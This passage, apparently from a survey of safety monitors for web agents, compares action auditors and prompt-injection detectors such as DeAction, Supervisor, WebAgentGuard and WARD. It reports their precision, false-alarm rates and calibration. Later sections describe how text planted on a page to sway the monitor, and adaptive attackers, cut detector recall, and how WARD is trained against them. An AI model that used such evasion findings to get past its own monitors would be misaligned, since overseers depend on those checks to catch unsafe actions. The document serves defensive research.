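A runtime monitor has to judge a recording before it is complete. Wen and colleagues therefore shortened recordings that contained violations to their first one to five steps and relabeled them. PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 91.0% after one step to 81.9% after five. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading, while the harmless steps that follow obscure it.

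The changing mix of cases seems a more likely explanation. Few violations can happen in a single step, so an auditor that always answered "no violation" would probably do well at first. Llama 3.2 3B behaves much like this, since its scores imply that it finds fewer than one in five violations in complete recordings. It was right 90.9% of the time after one step but only 56.9% after five. High accuracy after one step is therefore weak evidence that auditors can foresee violations.

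In a live test, PolicyGuard-4B blocked 72% of the actions that would have broken a policy and had the agent try again. The share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. These percentages would fit five and eight tasks out of 49, so the improvement may be only three tasks. Blocking a violation also doesn't ensure that the agent will find a permitted way to finish the task.

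### Does the action serve the task?

Ning and colleagues call an action aligned if it follows the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and plausibly contributes to the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful action can still be aligned. Their benchmark, MisActBench, contains 1,264 aligned and 1,000 misaligned actions from agents that operate websites or whole computers.

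DeAction approves obviously routine actions after a quick check. For any other action, a model looks for injected instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action means, predicts its outcome and compares that with the task. If the model flags the action, it sends its explanation to the agent, which can propose a different one.

The table compares DeAction with two older designs. Task Shield breaks the task and the action into small instructions and compares them. InferAct infers the task from the agent's behavior and compares it with the actual task. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

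| Model | Auditor | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Task Shield | 61% | 74% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | InferAct | 56% | 70% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | DeAction | 90% | 77% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Task Shield | 60% | 76% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | InferAct | 48% | 96% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeAction | 88% | 74% | 8% |

InferAct's 96% recall with Claude means little, because it also flagged four out of five harmless steps. DeAction is far better, but at its 7% false positive rate, it would still interrupt about three out of four harmless 20-step tasks if its errors were independent. Its false positive rate is probably lower in ordinary use, since the annotators removed uninformative steps such as waiting. A false alarm also does less harm when the agent can try again, and DeAction didn't reduce the agents' success on ordinary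 tasks.

More than half of the misaligned steps in MisActBench come from successful attacks on the agent. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) instead tests auditors without an attacker. Each auditor receives a harmless user request, the current screen and a proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was correct on 79.9% of 324 examples, GPT-5.1 on 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60.2%. These models are newer than the ones in WebGuard but no longer current.

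The hardest cases were actions that suited the task but went too far. In one, the user wants to clear the YouTube entries from the browser's history, and the agent could delete unrelated entries too. The auditors were only 43% to 57% accurate on the 58 examples from tasks with such a trap. Gemini made no mistakes on 49 actions from ordinary tasks.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then used Gemini to audit a live agent on 45 tasks with traps. Without the auditor, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent again finished 28 safely but 15 unsafely, and the auditor stopped the other two, one of which would have ended safely. Although the auditor could catch single bad actions in a test set, it gave the live agent very little protection, perhaps because the traps that fool an agent also fool the auditor.

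DeAction did poorly on the same examples. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy was 84% on MisActBench but 58% on OSGuard, where it labeled only 21% of the unsafe actions correctly. Part of the drop is because OSGuard has three possible answers instead of two. However, the same Claude model identified 48% of the unsafe actions with simple prompting, so DeAction's more elaborate analysis did not help here.

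### Trading missed incidents for false alarms

Models that miss less bad behavior tend to raise more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of good and bad behavior in question answering, coding and reasoning. It found a moderate correlation of −0.54 between a model's miss rate and its false alarm rate, though a few models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast, did comparatively well on both. The benchmark doesn't include web agents, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

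The prompt also affects the balance between missed violations and false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required auditors to quote evidence for any misbehavior they reported, the auditors missed fewer overt safety violations but raised many more false alarms. Asking for evidence probably encourages a model to find something suspicious. The requirement helped little when the misbehavior was spread across a long answer and no single passage proved it.

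Fine-tuning can make an auditor worse at whatever the training data leaves out. Training a small Qwen model on insecure code cut its miss rate for such code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of the cases in which a coding model had exploited a loophole in its task. The problem was milder in WebGuard, where training still helped on social and entertainment sites, but less than elsewhere.

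Newer models raise fewer false alarms, at least on recorded tool use. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly blocked 1.4% of 868 safe actions, compared with 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.7% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures cover only safe actions, so they don't show how many unsafe ones the models would let through.

The false alarms also clustered in records that contain a particular marker. Haiku blocked 239 of the 321 safe actions with the marker and 2 of the 547 without it. All 12 of Opus's false alarms were in marked records.

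### Slow, missing and uncertain verdicts

An auditor that explains its verdict takes longer than one that gives only the verdict. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, compared four language models with JEV, a model that answers fixed questions with ratings and probabilities but no explanation. They used 5,219 records of finished tasks, so the results apply to audits after the fact. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with precision and recall calculated only from valid verdicts.

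| Judge | Precision | Recall | Records with a valid verdict | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 77% | 79% | 95.5% | 1.0 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 92% | 64% | 94.4% | 33.3 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52% | 76% | 99.9% | 8.3 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93% | 49% | 58.8% | 35.9 s |
| Qwen3-Next | 92% | 37% | 94.4% | 28.7 s |

GLM's alarms were correct more often than JEV's, but it missed more incidents and cost about 76 times as much per verdict. Wang and Gao suggest having JEV screen the records and a slower model examine the suspicious ones. Half a minute per verdict would be impractical for checking every action of a live agent, since Vardanyan's agent needed only 6.8 seconds per step.

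DeepSeek V4 Pro's figures overstate its performance. On one benchmark, 98.7% of its valid verdicts were correct, but it gave a valid verdict on only 151 of 500 records. In live use, the other 349 would all go through if the system fails open and all be blocked if it fails closed.

If an auditor returns a score as well as a verdict, a system can pass uncertain cases to a person. This only works if the score is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups $b$ by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

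$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \dfrac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$

where $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in a group and $n$ the total. If an auditor is 90% confident in every verdict but right only 70% of the time, the error is 20 points.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that auditors trained on one kind of input can be wrong and overconfident on another. They scored auditors by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but 7.1 on ATBench, whose records of agent behavior have a different format. Its calibration error on ATBench was 45 points.

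The researchers trained their own small model, UniGuard-0.6B, on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation or a record of an agent's actions. The training rewarded it for treating all versions of a case alike and penalized overconfidence more than excessive caution. It scored between 65 and 75 on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, with calibration errors of 6 to 10 points. Its score on PolicyGuardBench was well below the specialist model's.

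Calibration training barely changed the F1 scores but made the confidence scores more useful. When Pham and colleagues accepted only confident verdicts, UniGuard could decide 73% to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% without the training. A person or a stronger model would still have to review about a quarter of cases, which is a lot if the auditor checks every click.

The same study tested two larger models on PolicyGuardBench. GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.0, though Wen and colleagues had measured 86.8 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading policies, so the difference probably reflects the prompt or the test setup. An auditor's score depends on the prompt and setup as well as the model, so changing the model or the prompt requires a new test.

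### Checking what a deceptive page claims

A deceptive page can mislead an agent without an explicit injected instruction. For instance, the agent might read in a survey that it must enter a bank card number to finish. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source web agents running on GPT-4o with 500 tasks of this kind. On average, the deception succeeded 67.5% of the time.

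The auditor model Supervisor makes two checks before an action runs. It compares the page with facts the user supplied, such as the real address of a company's personnel department. It also compares the action with limits it set in advance, based on the task, for which types of action the agent may need and how sensitive the data may be. If the task is to read job advertisements, the agent needs neither downloads nor an identity number, so Supervisor would block both.

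Both comparisons are necessary. The agents were misled most often, 81% of the time, when the page contradicted known facts but the requested action matched the task. For example, if the user wants to email an application to an employer, sending it to a lookalike address still matches the task, so only a comparison with the known address reveals the problem.

Supervisor reduced the success rate of these deceptions by an average of 78.1%, which would leave it at roughly 15%. On 500 ordinary tasks, it lowered the agents' completion rate from 81.7% to 79.0% and increased their running time by 7.7%. AGrail, which maintains its own list of safety checks, lowered the completion rate to 72.4% and gave less protection than Supervisor. A warning in the agent's instructions had almost no effect on ordinary tasks but gave the weakest protection.

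The choice of model inside Supervisor hardly mattered. With seven models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, between 16.6% and 18.2% of the deceptions in a sample of 100 tasks still succeeded. This is surprising given how widely models differed on OSGuard. One likely reason is that the test tasks often explicitly include relevant facts that real users rarely provide, for example that a job application requires no sensitive information.

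Wu and colleagues examined 50 cases that Supervisor missed. Some involved contradictions on text-heavy pages, and in others Supervisor did not classify an office address as personal information. Vague requests also caused errors. When the user only said "complete the form", Supervisor treated personal data as acceptable and let the agent fill in a malicious field for private information.

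## Models that scan the page for injected instructions

A page detector scans the page for deceptive text. Unlike an auditor, it doesn't need the proposed action as input, so it can run while the agent is still choosing an action, as Chrome's classifier does. If the detector finishes before the agent, it adds no delay.

A separate detector is useful because a model may recognize an injection and still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had fifteen models classify pages and, in a separate test, carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of the pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

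The main difficulty is that ordinary pages are full of instructions. A support page explains how to reset a password, a tutorial lists commands to type, and almost every button is labeled with an instruction. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, three harmless texts that resembled prompts lowered detection accuracy in Perplexity's tests from 90% to 81%.

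### BrowseSafe: the page's code

Perplexity's detector, BrowseSafe, takes a page's HTML and reports whether it contains an injection. In the sample code that accompanies the *BrowseSafe* model, the HTML is the only input, so the detector can't take the user's request into account. It also can't process text that appears only in an image. On Perplexity's own benchmark, it had an F1 score of about 91, compared with about 85 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents*. BrowseSafe passes uncertain cases to a larger, slower model.

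A detector can get a high score for the wrong reason. If most of the attacked pages in its training data are forum threads and most of the clean ones are news articles, it may simply learn to recognize forums. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. Most of the injections come from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers used these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Training minimizes

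$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{BCE}(f(x^+),1) + \text{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\big] + \lambda\,\text{Softplus}\big(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)\big)$

where $f$ is the detector's score, $x^+$ the attacked page and $x^-$ its clean copy. The terms in square brackets penalize wrong verdicts on either page (BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for yes-or-no answers). The last term adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above the clean page's score by more than a margin $m$. The rest of the page is the same in both versions, so only the injection can produce that difference.

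### WebSentinel: one part of the page at a time

A short injection can be hard to find in a long page, so *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two steps. It first uses fixed code patterns to pick out the kinds of HTML content that attackers have used before, such as forms, comments and emails. A language model finds the pop-ups, because their code varies too much for patterns. A model then examines each part together with a shortened version of the page. It checks, for example, whether a form duplicates another one or asks for sensitive data, and whether a message pressures the reader. WebSentinel gives a verdict on the page and the location of each suspicious part, so a site's owner can delete a malicious comment and find out who posted it.

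With GPT-4o in both roles, WebSentinel classified 99.1% of pages correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best competing method. It missed just over 1% of the pages attacked with EIA, which collects users' data through added page elements, and flagged just over 1% of a set of clean pages. Without the first step, those rates were 62% and 40%. When the second model received each part without the rest of the page, they were 50% and 55%.

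WebSentinel can only check the parts of a page that its first step extracts. The list of those parts is based on the same five attacks that Wang and colleagues used in the test, so the 99.1% is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks that use other parts of a page. Several patterns also rely on a particular site's code, such as Reddit's class names for comments, and someone has to update them when the site changes. Like BrowseSafe, WebSentinel receives neither the rendered page nor the user's request.

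### SnapGuard: the screenshot alone

Some agents work only from screenshots, so a detector may have no HTML to read. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe a detector for this case that doesn't need a language model. It first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image:

$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla x\rVert^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla x\rVert\big)^2$

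where $\lVert\nabla x\rVert$ is the size of the change in brightness at a pixel and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pixels. Ordinary pages mix text, photos and blank areas, which gives a high value. Du and colleagues found that attacked images tend to be more uniform, and they treat values below 4,450 as suspicious. Their two harmless examples scored about 17,000, and the two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard also extracts any text from the image, including faint text on a near-white background, and searches it for wording that requests an action or a password. It combines both signals into a single verdict.

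SnapGuard takes 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o. It caught 66% of attacks on average, and GPT-4o caught 55%. For one attack that alters product images, SnapGuard's recall was 75% on the images themselves but 13% on screenshots of whole pages. It also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged none. At that rate, 95% of harmless 20-step tasks would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. SnapGuard can't detect instructions that exist only in the HTML, and its input doesn't include the user's request.

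### WebAgentGuard: text and image together

In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) give their detector the user's request, the screenshot and the text of the HTML. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers yes or no. If it flags the page, the user has to approve the agent's next action, or the task ends. The researchers trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on pages that GPT-5 generated in 230 visual styles.

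The larger version caught 98% of attacks on similar synthetic pages and 90% of deceptive pop-ups on pages from popular websites. When it ran alongside a Browser Use agent, it stopped every attack in tests on three sites. Without a defence, 84% to 97% of those attacks succeeded.

WebAgentGuard removes scripts, styling and tag attributes from the HTML, so it can't detect an instruction hidden there. This is safe only if the agent doesn't receive those parts either. Chen and colleagues also describe two errors in which WebAgentGuard identified the injection early in its reasoning but later concluded that the page was safe.

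It is unclear whether the detector delays the agent. Chen and colleagues found that the larger version took 3.2 seconds per page, less than the 5.4 to 7.7 seconds their agents took to choose an action. In a later comparison, the same detector took about 10 seconds, longer than most of the agents it ran alongside. The two tests may have used different software to run the model.

### Comparing 25 other detectors

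That later comparison comes from *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), which tested a new detector of the same name against 25 other models on ordinary injected pages. WARD also reads the request, the HTML and the screenshot. Some of the researchers had already built WebAgentGuard and VPI, one of the attack sets in the test. They left out SnapGuard because it had no public code, and the results don't include WebSentinel either.

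The table shows selected results. WARD-Test is the researchers' own test set. The false positive rates on it are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The last four columns give recall on older attacks: deceptive pop-ups, EIA, VPI (misleading pop-ups, emails and messages) and WASP.

| Detector | WARD-Test recall | WARD-Test false positive rate | Pop-ups | EIA | VPI | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
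| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 99.6% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 3.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| BrowseSafe | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion | 78.4% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 85.2% | 1.3% | 76.1% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| WARD, 0.8 billion | 99.6% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

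Without special training for the job, the general-purpose models caught more attacks than the earlier specialized detectors in almost every column, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 also raised many false alarms on WARD-Test. Models trained to detect harmful requests were nearly useless here, and one of them, Llama Guard 3 Vision, caught no attacks.

WARD had an advantage on WARD-Test because the researchers produced the test pages with the same process as its training data, although the pages come from websites that weren't in that data. Its perfect recall on the older attacks is better evidence that it generalizes, but the results for EIA, VPI and WASP cover only attacked pages, so a detector that flagged every page would also score 100%.

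### The same detector on different benchmarks

*WebSentinel* reports very different results for BrowseSafe. The next table compares recall in *WARD* with recall in two other papers for attacks of the same name. Prompt Guard 2 is a small text classifier from Meta.

| Detector and attack | Earlier paper | Recall there | Recall in *WARD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe, VPI | *WebSentinel* | 89.6% | 0% |
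| BrowseSafe, WASP | *WebSentinel* | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| BrowseSafe, EIA | *WebSentinel* | 25.7% | 94.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, EIA | *WebAgentGuard* | 92.8% | 0.9% |
| WebAgentGuard (4 billion), pop-ups | *WebAgentGuard* | 70.6% | 37.6% |

None of the papers explains these gaps, but several causes are likely. One is that the attack may be missing from the input the detector reads. On the pop-up pages in *WARD*, every text-only detector was right almost exactly 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the pop-ups were probably only in the screenshots. If so, BrowseSafe's 0% there shows only that it can't read images. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' tests, the best text detector caught about 1% of the pop-up texts, while GPT-4o caught 75% of the screenshots.

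The format of the page affects detection even when the injection is in the text. Cao and colleagues reduce the HTML to its text and tag names. If they did this for BrowseSafe too, its input differed from the full HTML used in its sample code. *BrowseSafe++* isolates the effect of format by presenting the same page as HTML, as simplified text (Markdown) and as an accessibility tree. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages when they were presented as HTML and 7.4% when they were presented as Markdown.

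Detectors also learn features specific to particular attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on WASP, it caught 90% of the WASP attacks in the test but none of the other attacks. Two other detectors caught at least 98% of the EIA texts that contained an explicit instruction, but none of those that manipulated the agent without one.

Input length can also affect how often a detector flags harmless text. DataSentinel, a general-purpose text detector for prompt injection, flagged only 1.1% of the harmless short texts in Liu and colleagues' test. In Wang and colleagues' test on whole pages, it flagged at least 95% of the clean pages in four of five sets. It also caught every EIA, pop-up and WASP attack, so it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of those attacks without clean pages.

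Even a detector that handles short texts well can raise many false alarms on whole pages. When Liu and colleagues combined several text detectors, the combination flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issues. Their pages contained 6.7 such texts on average, so if the errors are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one flag is

$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 15.5\%$

### False alarms during ordinary tasks

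Cao and colleagues also ran the detectors while agents worked on WebArena, a set of test websites. They assumed the sites contained no attacks, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. The table shows the share of steps flagged with a GPT-4o agent, and how far task completion fell with two agents.

| Detector | Steps flagged (GPT-4o) | Fall in completion, GPT-4o | Fall in completion, Gemini 3 Flash |
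|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion | 7.17% | 5.9 points | 9.0 points |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 13.12% | 7.9 points | 11.5 points |
| WARD, 0.8 billion | 0.26% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| WARD, 2 billion | 0.25% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The tasks averaged nine or ten steps. If false alarms were independent from step to step, the two WebAgentGuard models would interrupt about 51% and 74% of tasks, far more than the fall in completion suggests. The alarms probably cluster on certain pages, and many of the interrupted tasks would have failed anyway. Gemini 3 Flash may have lost more tasks than GPT-4o because a more capable agent would otherwise complete more of the tasks that false alarms interrupt. With WARD, the agents lost fewer than four tasks in a thousand.

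False positive rates, like recall, don't carry over from one test to another. The larger WebAgentGuard model flagged 1.3% of harmless samples in WARD-Test but ten times that share of steps on WebArena. On the Reddit and GitLab sites, where users' posts often contain instructions, it flagged almost one step in five. Chen and colleagues tested only the shopping and map sites, where false alarms were less common, and reported that WebAgentGuard had a slight effect on ordinary tasks. They recovered part of the loss by letting the user confirm a flagged page once.

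Newer general-purpose models still raise many false alarms. These are results from *BrowseSafe++* on HTML pages:

| Detector | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed more attacks than GPT-6 Astra. All the general-purpose models used the same detection prompt, and a different prompt might change the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. It also costs about 18 cents per thousand pages, compared with at least 19 dollars for the frontier models.

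The researchers' collection method gives a rare indication of precision in live use. They started with about 603,000 pages that a deployed agent's classifier had flagged, and added others that matched suspicious phrases. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an injection, and only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, at most about one in ten of its flags was correct, unless the vote rejected many real attacks. The collection excludes injections that both the classifier and the phrase search missed, so recall measured on this benchmark is probably too high.

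Most of the injections in the collection were also weak. When the researchers replayed a sample against seven agents, the injections achieved the attacker's goal in only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After software revised the injected text in response to each agent's behavior, the attacks succeeded in 31% to 95%.

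## Page text aimed at the auditor, and training against it

An attacker who knows that a monitor reads the page can inject text meant to change the monitor's verdict, as well as text meant to change the agent's behavior. Like ordinary prompt injection, an injection aimed at the auditor works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one sequence of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. Page detectors have the same weakness.

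If an attacker changes the page, the auditor's input $x$ becomes $x'$, and its analysis $r'$ and verdict $y'$ depend on the changed text:

$r' \sim p(r \mid x', \text{policy}), \qquad y' \sim p(y \mid x', \text{policy}, r')$

The attacker's text can therefore influence the auditor's verdict directly and through its analysis. A rule-based monitor computes $R(\phi(x))$, so page text can affect the result only if $\phi$ extracts it. An attacker might mislead a spending rule by putting a false total on the page, but page text cannot change the spending limit.

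### Four ways for text to reach the auditor

The most direct way to attack an auditor is through the page's text. An auditor that reads the HTML will read any text in it that is hidden from the user. Text in a screenshot can also reach any model that reads images.

The proposed action can contain page text even if the auditor never receives the page. If the agent copies a customer review into a form, the review becomes part of the action. A short description such as "Click button 'Search'" also contains a label that the page's author wrote.

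A page's false claims can also reach the auditor through the agent's explanation of its action, because a misled agent may repeat them in its own words. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the agent's stated reasoning can sway models that judge recorded web tasks, even when the actions and screenshots stay the same.

Text aimed at a judge doesn't always change its verdict. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which planted claims of an earlier audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

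### Recall when the page addresses the detector

Cao and colleagues measured the effect on page detectors by adding text aimed at the detector to pages that already contained an ordinary injection. They used one wording for WebAgentGuard and another for their own detector, WARD. Neither wording was in the training data of the detector it targeted. The table shows how recall changed when they put the text in the HTML. The WARD model in the table had not been trained against such text.

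| Test set | WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | WARD, 0.8 billion, without special training |
|---|---|---|
| WARD-Test | 85.2% → 22.9% | 98.8% → 91.8% |
| Pop-ups | 76.1% → 54.8% | 99.7% → 83.0% |
| EIA | 84.7% → 26.8% | 100% → 35.2% |
| VPI | 78.1% → 51.3% | 98.7% → 62.8% |
| WASP | 58.3% → 37.6% | 100% → 38.1% |

On WARD-Test, the share of attacks that WebAgentGuard missed rose from 15% to 77%. The number of successful attacks might rise less, because the test didn't measure whether an agent would still follow the original injection with the extra text on the page.

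In the pop-up test, the original injection appeared only in the screenshot and the added text only in the HTML. Recall fell anyway, so text in one part of the input can change how a model judges another part.

WebAgentGuard's recall on WARD-Test was much higher, at 76.1%, when the added text was in both the HTML and the screenshot, perhaps because the visible copy made the page look more suspicious. But on the other four sets, text in both places also reduced recall. With text in both places, the larger, 2-billion-parameter version of WARD caught an average of 41% of attacks across the five sets, compared with 66% for the smaller version.

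This test covered only WebAgentGuard and WARD, so it doesn't show how a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.4 would perform. An auditor that judges actions might also respond differently, since it can compare the proposed action with the user's request.

### How WARD learns to resist

WARD's training starts with ordinary injections. The main dataset has 177,585 samples, a little under half of them malicious. Some malicious samples are real web pages with an inserted attack. Others come from ten imitation platforms, including shops and email services, where the attack appears in messages, comments or product descriptions. The dataset also includes harmless text inserted in the same kinds of places, so WARD can't succeed by flagging everything that looks added.

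Gemini 3 Flash writes an explanation for each sample, along with a verdict and the location of any injection. If the verdict or location is wrong, Gemini gets a hint and tries again. WARD then learns to produce the explanation, the attacker's goal, the location and the verdict.

To prepare WARD for page text aimed at it, Cao and colleagues added such text to 10,500 of the malicious samples. They put the text in the HTML for a third of these samples, in the screenshot for another third and in both for the rest. They then continued training WARD on these samples plus 10,500 harmless ones, to keep it from flagging too many ordinary pages.

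The harmless samples come from the main dataset, which contains no text aimed at the detector, so WARD can learn to treat such text as evidence of an attack. This is usually reasonable, because ordinary pages rarely contain text addressed to a security model, but it might cause false alarms on pages about these attacks. WARD's low false positive rate on ordinary tasks doesn't rule this out, since few of those tasks are likely to have included such pages.

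The training up to this point uses fixed attacks. It continues with three rounds in which the attacks change in response to WARD, each on a different group of websites:

1. An attacker model writes an attack for a particular page. It can use the record of earlier successes and failures, including WARD's explanations.
2. A validator model checks that the attack is present, serves its intended goal and could plausibly mislead an agent. Without this check, the attacker could "win" with harmless text, and WARD would learn to flag harmless text.
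3. WARD judges the page. If it detects the attack, the attacker can try again, up to a limit of five attempts per page. The process continues until the attacker has ten successes on each site.
4. The successful attacks become training data, along with harmless pages. The updated WARD then faces the next round.

The update uses reinforcement learning. WARD writes six answers for each page, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. With $y$ for the correct verdict, $\ell$ for the correct location, and $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{\ell}$ for WARD's answers, the reward is

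$$
R = \begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } \hat{y}=y \text{ and } \hat{\ell}=\ell \\
0.5 & \text{if } \hat{y}=y \text{ and } \hat{\ell}\neq\ell \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

WARD gets half the reward if it flags an attacked page but locates the injection in the wrong place. The correct location for a harmless page is "none". Missed attacks and false alarms both get no reward, so the balance between these two errors depends largely on the mix of pages in the training data.

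### Perfect recall, then ten attempts

After training on text aimed at the detector, both versions of WARD caught every attack in the test described above, on all five sets and wherever the text was added. This shows that WARD recognizes the test wording on many different pages. But all 1,500 malicious pages in WARD-Test used that one wording, so the result is weak evidence of how WARD would handle other text an attacker might write. Some sets are also small. WASP has only 84 attacks, and a detector that missed 3.5% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all.

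The same models did much worse against an attacker who could adapt. The last two columns of the table show the share of pages on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, before and after the three adaptive training rounds.

| WARD version | Recall in the fixed test, before and after the rounds | Pages with a successful attack, before the rounds | Pages with a successful attack, after the rounds |
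|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 100% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| 2 billion | 100% | 21.9% | 3.1% |

The smaller model had perfect recall even though attacks succeeded on more than a quarter of the pages. The adaptive rounds reduced this share by about four-fifths but left the fixed score unchanged. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues more generally that a detector that scores somewhat better on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder to evade with adaptive attacks.

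The final rates are consistent with nine and five pages out of 160, so the difference between the two versions may be due to chance. Both rates were close to zero after five attempts. WARD's code and models are public, so a real attacker isn't limited to ten attempts and can privately test as many versions of an attack as they like, then publish only one that works.

The websites in this test were new to WARD, but the attacker and validator worked as they had during training, so the result shows how well WARD resists the kind of attacker it trained against. An attacker using a different method might succeed more often. WARD may also miss attacks that change a page's pixels imperceptibly and contain no readable instruction. Cao and colleagues consider these less practical, partly because the attacker needs access to the agent's model or a similar one.

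One of the attacks that got past WARD gave the agent false search results on a classified ads site. The results matched the user's request and looked like an ordinary feature of the site. Making WARD stricter might catch more such attacks, but it would also flag more genuine recommendations.

### A different adaptive attack

The adaptive attack in *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test. It targets models that answer questions, summarize documents and complete code. Cao and colleagues ran it on WARD with GPT-5.1 as the attacker, so both the attacker and the type of text differed from those in WARD's training. The attack succeeded in about 3% of 1,700 cases against either version, and in no more than 9% on any of the 13 datasets.

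However, the comparison doesn't include a false positive rate for these texts, so WARD's 3% is hard to interpret. Another detector in Geng and colleagues' tests, Attention Tracker, reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 1%, but it flagged so many harmless texts that average task performance without an attack fell from 74% to 15%.

### The dispute over PromptArmor

WARD needed special training to resist text aimed at it. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model can do the same with only a good prompt. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) argues that a model can detect injections even if it would follow them as an agent. PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model whether some text contains an injection and, if so, which part is injected. Software then removes that part before the agent reads the rest.

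They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for banking, travel, messaging and office work. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and no defence, attacks succeeded 55% of the time. When GPT-4.1 also served as the detector, no attacks succeeded. It missed 0.13% of the injected texts and flagged 0.56% of the harmless ones. The results in *BrowseSafe++* are similar, since models there often recognized the injections they had followed.

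Geng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result. The table compares attack success rates with and without PromptArmor in the two studies.

| | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Tool use in banking, travel, messaging and office work | Question answering, summarization, document retrieval and code |
| Model | GPT-4.1 as agent and detector | Qwen3-4B as the default model |
| Fixed attacks, without → with PromptArmor | 55% → 0% | 56% → 50% |
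| Adaptive attacks, without → with PromptArmor | 37% → 0.3% | 99% → 92% |

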